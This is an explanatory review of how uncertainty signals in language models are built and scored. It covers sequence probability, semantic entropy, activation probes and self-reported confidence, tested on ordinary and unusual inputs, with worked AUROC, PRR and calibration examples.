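# Evaluating uncertainty signals in language models on ordinary and unusual inputs

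## What an uncertainty signal is, what counts as unusual input, and how signals are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Such models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers can seldom tell them apart by the wording. An uncertainty signal is a score for a question and its answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The simplest signal is based on the sequence probability, which is the probability the model gives to its whole answer, and it assigns higher scores to less probable answers. Other signals come from comparing several answers to the same question, asking the model how sure it is, or reading its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

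A system with a good uncertainty signal can hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues count probabilities, entropies and distances as signals, so long as they help with tasks like these. A signal can therefore be useful even if nobody can say what a score of 0.7 means.

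Most of the difficulty with uncertainty signals arises when the questions change. A signal may separate good answers from bad ones on trivia but fail on medical questions, or on trivia with a misleading hint attached. Testing for this requires questions grouped by how they differ from the familiar ones, and an agreed scoring method.

### Wrong answers and odd inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input is unusual because it comes from a different source than the training data. This is a different task from predicting that an answer is wrong, but the two have shared methods for a decade. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed a single score for both, the probability that a classifier assigns to its top label.

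*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines error detection and oddness detection separately. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, a perfect error detector flags x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). A perfect oddness detector flags x exactly when x lies outside the training distribution. The second definition does not involve f, so a good model and a bad one with the same training data would have the same perfect oddness detector.

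To test oddness detection at its best, they then used the known labels of image collections to simulate a detector that never mistakes an odd image for an ordinary one. They counted how many of two classifiers' errors it caught across 27 test sets. When the odd images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, missing those on ordinary images. When the odd images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the classifier, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

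The confusion does as much damage in the other direction, when a model's uncertainty is used to detect unusual inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels to choose. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog. Their language example uses a version of BART, an older language model, that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of Multi-NLI, the dataset it was trained on. At a threshold that let 95% of Multi-NLI items pass as familiar, more than 95% of items from a second dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI, also passed. The signal was therefore useless for detecting unusual inputs, though it may have been fine for detecting errors, at least on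 SNLI. SNLI sets the same task as Multi-NLI, so a model whose skill carries over should be confident there.

Text generators show the same split. Ren and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), studied perplexity, a per-token version of sequence probability that is low when the model assigns a text high probability. A model trained to summarise one news collection, XSum, gave lower perplexity to articles from another, CNN/DailyMail, than to those from XSum. Density scores measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. Vashurin and colleagues describe them as good at detecting unusual inputs, but most of them ranked answers badly on every task in the benchmark. On answers of 7 to 24 characters, one such score, Mahalanobis distance, got a prediction-rejection ratio of −0.48 (0 is chance, 1 is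 perfect), against 0.67 for sequence probability. The test items came from the same datasets as the density scores' reference data, so there were few unusual inputs to detect, though there were still many errors.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting errors and detecting unusual inputs should be evaluated together. Guérin and colleagues would score every detector on errors alone, and *FailSAE* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, calls the two tasks fundamentally different. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats them as complementary and assesses classifiers on both together. Warnings of either kind may well be useful in a deployed system. But a test of an uncertainty signal must score how well it detects errors, because a signal that only detects unusual inputs can score very well on a test that mixes ordinary and unusual inputs, as a later calculation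 shows.

### Unusual compared with what?

An input is unusual only by comparison with some body of data, and for a language model there are at least three candidates.

The model's own training text is the natural reference for deciding whether an input is unusual, but it is the least usable one because outsiders mostly do not know what it contains. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with such vast training sets. The experimenters therefore trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, and then added one typo per word to a chosen share of the words. Typos are new to that model, but nobody can be sure that a given set of exam questions is new to a commercial model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model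 can therefore look robust simply because the benchmark resembles its training text.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. It has training data of its own, and here the experimenter knows exactly what went in. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, build their whole test on this. They leave the test questions alone and change only what the probe learns from, in five settings:

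1. training examples from the same dataset as the test;
2. a mixture of other datasets, for the same task and for different ones;
3. one other dataset for the same task;
4. several datasets for a different task;
5. one dataset for a different task.

The amount of training data stays constant. A trivia question can be ordinary for one probe and far from the training data of another, even though the language model is the same. Sequence probability isn't trained on examples, so it gets the same score in all five settings.

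Even a signal that needs no training needs a threshold for withholding answers, and someone has to choose it using a set of examples. That set is the third candidate for defining unusual input. Suppose a model gives each token of its answers a probability of 0.9. A four-token trivia answer then has a sequence probability of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and a thirty-token summary has 0.9³⁰, about 0.04. A threshold chosen on trivia would reject nearly every summary, good or bad. Summaries are unusual relative to the examples used to choose the threshold, even though the model may have seen thousands of them in training.

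In all three cases, the line between ordinary and unusual inputs is partly a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs step by step. At the second step, a classifier had lost about 13 points of accuracy but was still right four times out of five. The researchers found no principled place to draw the line. They considered calling a set of inputs unusual once accuracy on it falls below a fixed level, but whether a set is unusual would then depend on the model as well as the inputs, and the definition couldn't be applied to a single input. Test designers can avoid the question by building a known difference into each class of items and stating what it is.

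### Eight classes of input

The suite has one ordinary class of input and seven unusual ones. The examples below assume a signal whose probe or threshold was fitted on short, neatly written general-knowledge questions.

| Class | Example | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | Answer: 1969 |
| Topic shift | Which enzyme does the drug allopurinol inhibit? | Answer: xanthine oxidase |
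| Style shift | wat yr did apolo 11 land on teh moon | Answer: 1969 |
| Misleading prompt | My teacher says it was 1971. In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | Answer 1969 in spite of the hint |
| Long input | A forty-page history of space flight, followed by the ordinary question | Answer: 1969 |
| Near-miss fact | Did Apollo 11 land on the Moon in July 1968? | Say no, and give the right year |
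| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Correct the premise: leopards have no wings |
| Nonsense | How many litres of Tuesday does Apollo 11 weigh? | Abstain: say that the question has no meaning |

Questions in the first five classes have a normal right answer, and only their subject or presentation changes. Li, Lu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for image classifiers. They separate covariate shifts, such as noise or a change from photographs to cartoons, which leave the correct label unchanged, from semantic shifts, which introduce something that none of the available labels fits. False premises and nonsense are closer to semantic shifts, since no direct answer is correct. In the answerable classes, "I don't know" does less harm than a wrong answer, but the desired behaviour is still to give the right answer.

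Unusual items work best when each is paired with an ordinary version that differs only in the intended way. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes several such pairs. One uses a multiple-choice question on the value of (1+i)¹⁰, where the correct option is D, 32i. The unusual version adds an option E that reads "The correct answer is A". Another pair asks which book a passage comes from, and the passage is 10 to 64 words long in the ordinary version and 128 in the unusual one. Because 128 words is long only relative to the ordinary version, a test suite should give the lengths it uses in words or tokens.

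Some classes of unusual input need a rule to separate them. A near-miss question asks about a false detail, while a false-premise question takes something false for granted. "Did Apollo 11 land in 1968?" is a near-miss, and "Why did Apollo 11 land in 1968 and not a year later?" has a false premise, although the error is the same. A near-miss can also occur in the answer, as when a model replies "1968" to the ordinary question of when Apollo 11 landed. The nonsense class is for questions that no single corrected fact would repair. *BSBench* (2025) collects impossible tasks such as finding the largest prime number, but that example would fit better under false premises because one fact corrects it (there is no largest prime).

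What counts as the right behaviour also determines the correctness label, the mark of right or wrong against which a signal is scored. Under the marking rules in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the source of the winged leopards, a response passes if it declines to answer or points out the mistaken assumption, even if it then answers a corrected question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions together with answerable ones, defines abstention just as broadly, as any response that refrains from answering directly, whether by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or pointing to what makes the question unanswerable. Another language model sorted the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample. A 12% error rate in the labels could obscure a small difference between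 two signals.

Many detection benchmarks treat abstentions differently, and copying their rule would ruin two of the classes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, marks each response as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and leaves the abstentions out of the scoring. That is defensible for ordinary questions, but for nonsense it would remove the responses that were right and leave only errors.

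An evaluation also has to record what the model does separately from what the signal shows. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, represent internally whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain. A signal could therefore be right even when the model's behaviour is wrong. Behaviour is also changing quickly. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, a report on a test called BullshitBench, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, after which Anthropic's Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of such prompts. When a model hardly ever errs on a class of inputs, there are very few errors for a signal to detect.

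### Scoring a signal

For example, an uncertainty signal might give three correct answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three wrong answers scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of wrong answers × number of correct answers)

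Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the three correct ones gives nine pairs. The wrong answers at 0.7 and 0.9 rank above all three correct ones, which accounts for six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.4 ranks above the correct ones at 0.1 and 0.3 but below the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, while guessing would give 0.5. Signals usually have a lower AUROC on real questions. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), the best signal on the trivia collection TriviaQA reached 0.731 for the model Llama 3 (8B) and 0.761 for Gemma 3 (27B).

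The formula is undefined when a class contains only right answers or only wrong ones. It also shows why the classes need separate scores. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 ordinary questions right, but only 10 of 100 nonsense questions. A signal that scores every nonsense question 1 and every ordinary question 0 can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either class, so its AUROC in each is 0.5. When the classes are pooled, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and ties in another 18%. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the signal only separates nonsense questions from ordinary ones.

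AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong. When quality varies by degree, as it does for summaries, evaluators must pick a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues say that earlier work picked it rather arbitrarily. They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which accepts graded quality. To compute it, evaluators discard the most uncertain answer, then the next, as a system using the signal would, and track the average quality of the remaining answers.

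PRR = (A_signal − A_random) ÷ (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under the curve of the remaining answers' quality. A_signal uses the signal's rejection order, A_random uses a random order, and A_perfect uses an order that puts every wrong answer first. With six answers, the average over six steps can replace the area.

| Answers kept | Accuracy, this signal | Accuracy, perfect order |
|---|---|---|
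| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.808 |

Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.50 on average, so the PRR is (0.753 − 0.5) ÷ (0.808 − 0.5), or about 0.82. A negative PRR means the signal does worse than random rejection.

Two rankings with the same AUROC can have different PRRs. For example, six answers ranked from most to least certain could be ordered C W C C W W or C C W W C W, where C is correct and W is wrong. Both orders have an AUROC of 7/9, but the first has a PRR of 0.55 and the second 0.68. PRR penalizes a wrong answer near the confident end more heavily because that answer stays in the kept set for longer.

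Both measures look only at the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size: among answers to which a system attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Confidence here is one minus the uncertainty score, and two bins divide at 0.5. The confident bin holds 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67. The other holds 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.27 and an accuracy of 0.33. Mean confidence and accuracy differ by about 0.07 in each bin, so the ECE is about 0.07. Halving every uncertainty score preserves the order, so AUROC and PRR do not change, but all six answers land in the confident bin with a mean of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE rises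 to 0.25. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. With ten, each of the original six answers has its own bin, and the ECE is 0.33. Researchers disagree about which of these measures should be used to choose between signals.

### What each kind of signal needs from the model

Signals differ in how much access to the model they require. Some need only text, as when the experimenter asks the model to state its confidence or checks whether several of its answers agree. Sequence probability and related signals need token probabilities. Probes and density scores need activations, which in practice means having the model's weights and running it oneself. Li and colleagues call these three levels black-box, gray-box and white-box in *OpenHalDet*. Vashurin and colleagues use only two names and count token probabilities as white-box, as do Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *The Origins of Stochasticity*,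 so the same signal can have different labels in different papers.

Companies that sell access to their strongest models often return only text. Comparing all three kinds of signal on the same answers therefore requires models with public weights, and researchers with modest computing budgets have to use small ones. The main tests in *OpenHalDet* used Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a few more at 70 billion. Stacey and colleagues used models of 8 and 9 billion. Ou and colleagues tested 21 signals on models of 1 to 4 billion, plus the far larger DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed only through its maker's interface. Kirichenko and colleagues could include closed models such as GPT-4o and o1 because abstention is visible in the text.

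Model size may affect which signals work best. P(True), for example, is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked to judge its own answer. Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than chance on models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. They suspect the models were too small, since earlier work found that it beat sequence probability on models with 70 billion or more. Ou and colleagues also found that signals based on self-assessment did better on the larger models within each family. Poor results on a small open model are therefore weak evidence against such signals on a large closed one.

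## Four views on where to look for a model's uncertainty

Researchers disagree about how to measure a model's uncertainty. Some use the probability the model assigns to its answer, some use how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, some use its internal activations, and some ask the model how confident it is. Each approach performs best in some experiments, but the result often depends on which versions of the other approaches the experimenters chose for comparison.

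### The probability of the answer is enough

On this view the model has already done the work. If an answer y has T tokens, y₁ to y_T, its sequence probability given the question x is the product of the token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The usual uncertainty score is −log p(y | x), which is zero for an answer with probability 1 and rises as the probability falls. It requires no extra generation.

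Researchers mostly used this score as a baseline, without much theory behind it. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) derive it from proper scoring rules in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome, and it is proper if no forecast has a better expected grade than the true probabilities. The best-known one, the logarithmic score, gives a forecast a penalty of −log of the probability it assigned to the outcome. The average penalty over all the answers a model might give is the entropy of its answers, −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x). Nobody can list all possible answers, so entropy has to be estimated from samples. The zero-one score gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most probable answer, y*, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 − p(y* | x), which ranks questions in the same order as −log p(y* | x) and requires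 only one answer.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on two questions. On the first, two alternatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. On the second, forty alternatives have 0.01 each. The entropy is 1.30 bits for the first question and 3.10 for the second, while the zero-one measure is 0.4 for both. If the system always gives the top answer and the model's probabilities are right, the chance of an error is 0.4 on both questions, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread.

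This view depends on the assumption in the second "if". In the full derivation, the expected score also includes a term for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Aichberger and colleagues, like the researchers who use entropy, leave this term out because it is hard to estimate.

Finding y* exactly is also impossible in practice, so they use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step but can miss the most probable answer. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, greedy decoding returns an answer with probability 0.30, even if starting with B (0.4) leads to a continuation with probability 0.9 and a total of 0.36. The approximation was good enough on TriviaQA, where the probability of a greedy answer was a significantly better signal than that of a randomly sampled one, and a wider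 search for the most probable answer added little.

Length causes more trouble, because every extra token lowers the product. The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the T tokens, which is equivalent to taking the T-th root of p(y | x). But averaging can hide the model's uncertainty about a single token. Suppose a model answers "1969" as a single token with probability 0.5. If it puts the same date in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens have probability 0.99 each, the sequence probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, while the length-normalised probability rises from 0.50 to 0.92. Aichberger and colleagues report that length normalisation can make the estimate worse.

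They tested the greedy score on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, web-search questions and school arithmetic. Its average AUROC was 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five entropy measures that each used ten sampled answers. It ranked first in 10 of 12 settings with short answers, but in only three of six with full-sentence answers. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues compared 46 signals on four tasks and three older open models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Sequence probability was among the best on average, although its rank varied considerably between settings, and they recommend it as a baseline that needs little compute.

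### Disagreement among samples is better

The main objection to sequence probability is that it mixes doubt about wording with doubt about facts. If a model divides its probability evenly among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", no answer gets more than a third, even though the model never wavers about the city. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed into a general error detector, measures the spread over meanings:

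1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model or a smaller specialised model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of each group c as a share q_c of the total, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c.

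If token probabilities are unavailable, the fraction of answers in each group can replace q_c, and this discrete version performed about as well.

Suppose five sampled answers fall into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1 by meaning, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The largest group contributes 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.53 bits and each of the others contributes 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.46 bits, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, and five different meanings would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

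Farquhar and colleagues try to detect what they call confabulations, arbitrary errors that can change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their method assumes that a model's answers will vary like this when it lacks the fact, so the method misses errors that appear in every sample.

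Semantic entropy also takes far more computation than sequence probability. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair has two directions of entailment to check, although a program can skip some comparisons once groups have formed. The program can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program treated the two as different meanings, which made the entropy too high.

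Across 30 combinations of model and task with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a probe. This lead is large, but the comparison used length-normalised ordinary entropy and omitted the probability of a single greedy answer. When Aichberger and colleagues included that probability, semantic entropy lost its advantage on short answers, and the two methods tied on full sentences.

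Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, object that sampling measures uncertainty about the question, whereas a user wants to know how uncertain the displayed answer is. In the five-answer example, the score is 1.92 bits no matter which of the four meanings the system displays.

The most striking evidence for sampling comes from very small models. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) compared semantic entropy with token entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities averaged over an answer. Four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters took five standard tests of reading, reasoning and school science. Each could pass a question to a larger model when its entropy was high. Seven pairings of small and large models, each run on the five tests, made 35 settings. In 32 of them,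 the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. On one multiple-choice question whose answer was B, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose D with a token entropy of 0.000. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, as in the pattern above. The program passed the question to a larger Qwen model, which answered it correctly.

Declining to answer questions with high semantic entropy raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but took about 640 tokens per question instead of 2 to 120. The method didn't help Gemma 3 (1B), because it gave the same wrong answers every time and its semantic entropy was therefore near zero.

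This is weaker evidence for semantic entropy than it looks. Each setting had only 20 to 50 questions, and because several pairings shared a small model, the 35 settings contain only 20 distinct combinations of small model and test. Mudgal reports accuracy after passing questions on, but gives no AUROC and does not compare this with passing on the same number of questions at random. A better model answering up to 80% of the questions will raise accuracy even if the signal is worthless. Mudgal also reports that the small models gave every token a probability above 0.999, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Under those settings a model should produce the same answer five times, so the scattered samples and the near-zero token entropies can't both describe the same prompt and settings. Mudgal does not explain the difference.

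Token entropy still works well in larger models. In an experiment designed to test probes, it reached an AUROC of 0.938 on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 (8B), compared with 0.910 for semantic entropy.

### Activations hold more than the output shows

A model's activations contain thousands of numbers per token at every layer. Supporters of probes argue that some of those numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the output doesn't. To build a probe, an experimenter collects questions and answers, labels each answer right or wrong, runs the model over the text, and saves the activations h from one layer. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

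probability of error = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

After training, each score takes very little compute, just one multiplication of w by h. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the labels. The method assumes that a weighted sum of activations can separate right answers from wrong ones. It also assumes that the same weights will work on questions unlike those in the training set, but they often don't.

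How well a detector works depends on which layer it reads, and there is no agreed choice of layer. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a common method, which is to train a separate probe on every layer and keep the one with the best AUROC on development data, a set of questions kept out of the final test. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a simpler detector from the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers, using fifty labelled questions. Its best layer was 56–70% of the way through each of five models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a layer 95% of the way through. Choosing the layer on the test questions would inflate the result, because the best of, say, thirty layers will score well partly by luck.

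Experimenters also have to turn many tokens into one score. Reading only the last token is common, and *ReLope* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found it the strongest fixed choice. The same study trains a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) instead averages the activations over all tokens. Averaging can hide a local error. If one token in a thirty-token answer scores 0.9 and the others 0.1, the mean is 0.13 and the maximum is 0.9. But experimenters have to train a probe the same way they will use it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), which looked for concepts rather than correctness, found that weights fitted to the last token did worse when experimenters applied them to every token and took the maximum.

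Obeso and colleagues probably make the best case for probes. They had models write long factual texts, then used Claude with web search to mark each name, date and citation as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The probe scores every token as the model writes, and each name or date receives the highest score among its tokens. They trained the probe using this maximum. On Llama 3.3 (70B), this simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.714 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable weights to the model itself raised the AUROC to 0.905, though that can change what the model writes.

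The advantage was smaller and less consistent on short answers. On TriviaQA, the linear probe beat token entropy for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.948 to 0.842) but lost to it for the 8-billion-parameter model (0.918 to 0.938). Farquhar and colleagues' probe had also lost to semantic entropy, but it used the final hidden state and one label per answer. Whether probes beat sampling therefore depends on which probe is used.

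Obeso and colleagues also gave each model texts written by other models and scored them with that model's own probe. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own texts. They conclude that the probes mostly detect signs of factual error that different models share. A probe that detects errors in other models' texts too may be just as useful, but it is weaker evidence that a model has information about its own errors that its output doesn't show.

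### The model can be asked

The remaining view is that judging an answer is a separate task for a model from producing it. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong, and the same might be true of a language model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two forms of this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

P(True) is the probability of the reply "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. Other wordings such as "Yes" take some of the probability, so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the two expected replies:

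confidence = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has probability 0.30 and "False" 0.10, the confidence is 0.75 and the uncertainty score is 0.25. The method requires one more prompt and one token of output. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and improved further when the prompt included several of the model's other sampled answers for comparison. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

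P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, without needing a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer and trained it on the share of sampled answers that were right, so a question with 12 right answers out of 20 would have a target of 0.6. They read the score at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. Despite the name, the model isn't asked whether it knows the answer. Like a probe, the method needs labels and access to the model's weights. Training on trivia partly carried over to arithmetic, code and story completion, but the scores were poorly calibrated there.

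The simplest approach is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this after each answer and discards replies that contain no usable number. This works with any chatbot, but it assumes that the number depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and not merely on how people usually talk about confidence.

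Tao and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 80 open and closed models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They compared three signals: the confidence the model stated as a number, the length-normalised probability of its response, and another language model's rating of how much the response hedged with words such as "probably". The hedging rating had the best AUROC and calibration overall. This was partly because small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the rater marked those responses, many of which were wrong, as highly uncertain. The comparison is also a poor test of the first view, because the probability was averaged over a response that included reasoning.

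Other comparisons find the opposite or give mixed results. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models and found that stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and African languages. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a True/False check with length-normalised answer probability on school science questions. The check cut the expected calibration error from 0.134 to 0.064 for Phi-2, but raised it from 0.119 to 0.272 for Qwen (1.5B). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the better signal can change with how the signals are measured, even when the answers stay the same. A test suite therefore has to fix the prompt, the treatment of unusable replies and the form of the probability score before comparing these signals.

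### Where the views part

Supporters of sampling argue mainly that it still works when the inputs change. Semantic entropy has no training set for new questions to differ from, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' trained probe did worse when its training data came from other datasets. But a signal that needs no training can still do well on one task and poorly on another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their signals, most of them untrained, in each setting and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the task, the average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13, so the ranking on one task barely predicted the ranking on another.

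The views also differ on whether a signal should track error or hesitation. If a model is asked five times to name a French city, it might answer Paris, Lyon, Paris, Nice and Lille. The semantic entropy is again 1.92 bits, although every answer is right. Sequence probability would also be low. Both signals measure how widely a model spreads its probability, and both leave out the term for how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Probes learn from labels of right and wrong, so they could in principle catch a confident error, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. P(True) could too, if the model recognises that an answer it would readily write is false. Whether either does so in practice depends on the errors. For example, a probe trained mostly on hesitant mistakes may learn only to detect hesitation.

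A signal that takes more computation may add little to a simpler one. In Agnimo and colleagues' comparison, two of the best signals required an extra language model or repeated sampling, yet their rankings of answers correlated with those of plain sequence probability at 0.78 or more. On one task, in which answers had to stay faithful to supplied documents, the strongest signal for Llama 2 (13B) was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Probes also need to be compared with simple baselines. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would solve a programming task with an AUROC of 0.881 before the model wrote any code, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Kadavath and colleagues similarly caution that P(IK) may partly reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the particular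 model knows.

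## Ranking, calibration or a stable threshold: which measure should decide

Whether one signal beats another can depend on how evaluators score them, and the right measure depends on how people will use the signal. Suppose a hospital has time to check 100 of a model's 1,000 answers. It needs to find the 100 most doubtful, so only the order of the scores matters, and AUROC and PRR measure that. A program that weighs the value of a right answer against the harm of a wrong one needs actual probabilities. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the program should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.9, and a poorly calibrated score can make it answer too often or too rarely. A chatbot that withholds every answer with an uncertainty score above a fixed cut-off needs that cut-off to keep working when the questions change, which neither AUROC nor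 calibration error on a single dataset tests.

### A perfectly calibrated score can be useless

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses a constant score to argue that calibration should not be the only test. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a signal that always reports a confidence of 0.7 has a calibration error of zero, because all the answers fall into one bin whose mean confidence equals its accuracy. But the signal gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help in choosing which answers to check.

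Calibration also depends on the test set. The study illustrates this using only the questions the model got wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high. This test is harsh, since a signal could pass it only by recognising every error. But the problem also arises when evaluators group questions without looking at the results. Suppose the 70% accuracy comes from equal numbers of ordinary questions, with 90% right, and misleading prompts, with 50% right. A constant confidence of 0.7 is then perfectly calibrated on the whole set but off by 0.2 in each class. Evaluators therefore need to measure calibration, like AUROC, separately for each class.

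One response is to use a measure on which a constant can't get the best score so easily. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that judge other models' outputs, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and binned calibration error as a secondary check. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. In the example above, the constant 0.7 scores 0.21, while a signal that gives 0.9 for ordinary questions and 0.5 for misleading ones scores 0.17. Both have a calibration error of zero on the whole set. The second signal still can't rank answers within either class.

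Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. With some labelled answers, an evaluator can fit a rising curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, changing their values but not their order. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a correction on one set of questions and applied it to another. On a 100-point scale, the expected calibration error fell by an average of 13.88 points, while the AUROC rose by only 0.24. The correction transferred less well when it was fitted on or applied to PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects.

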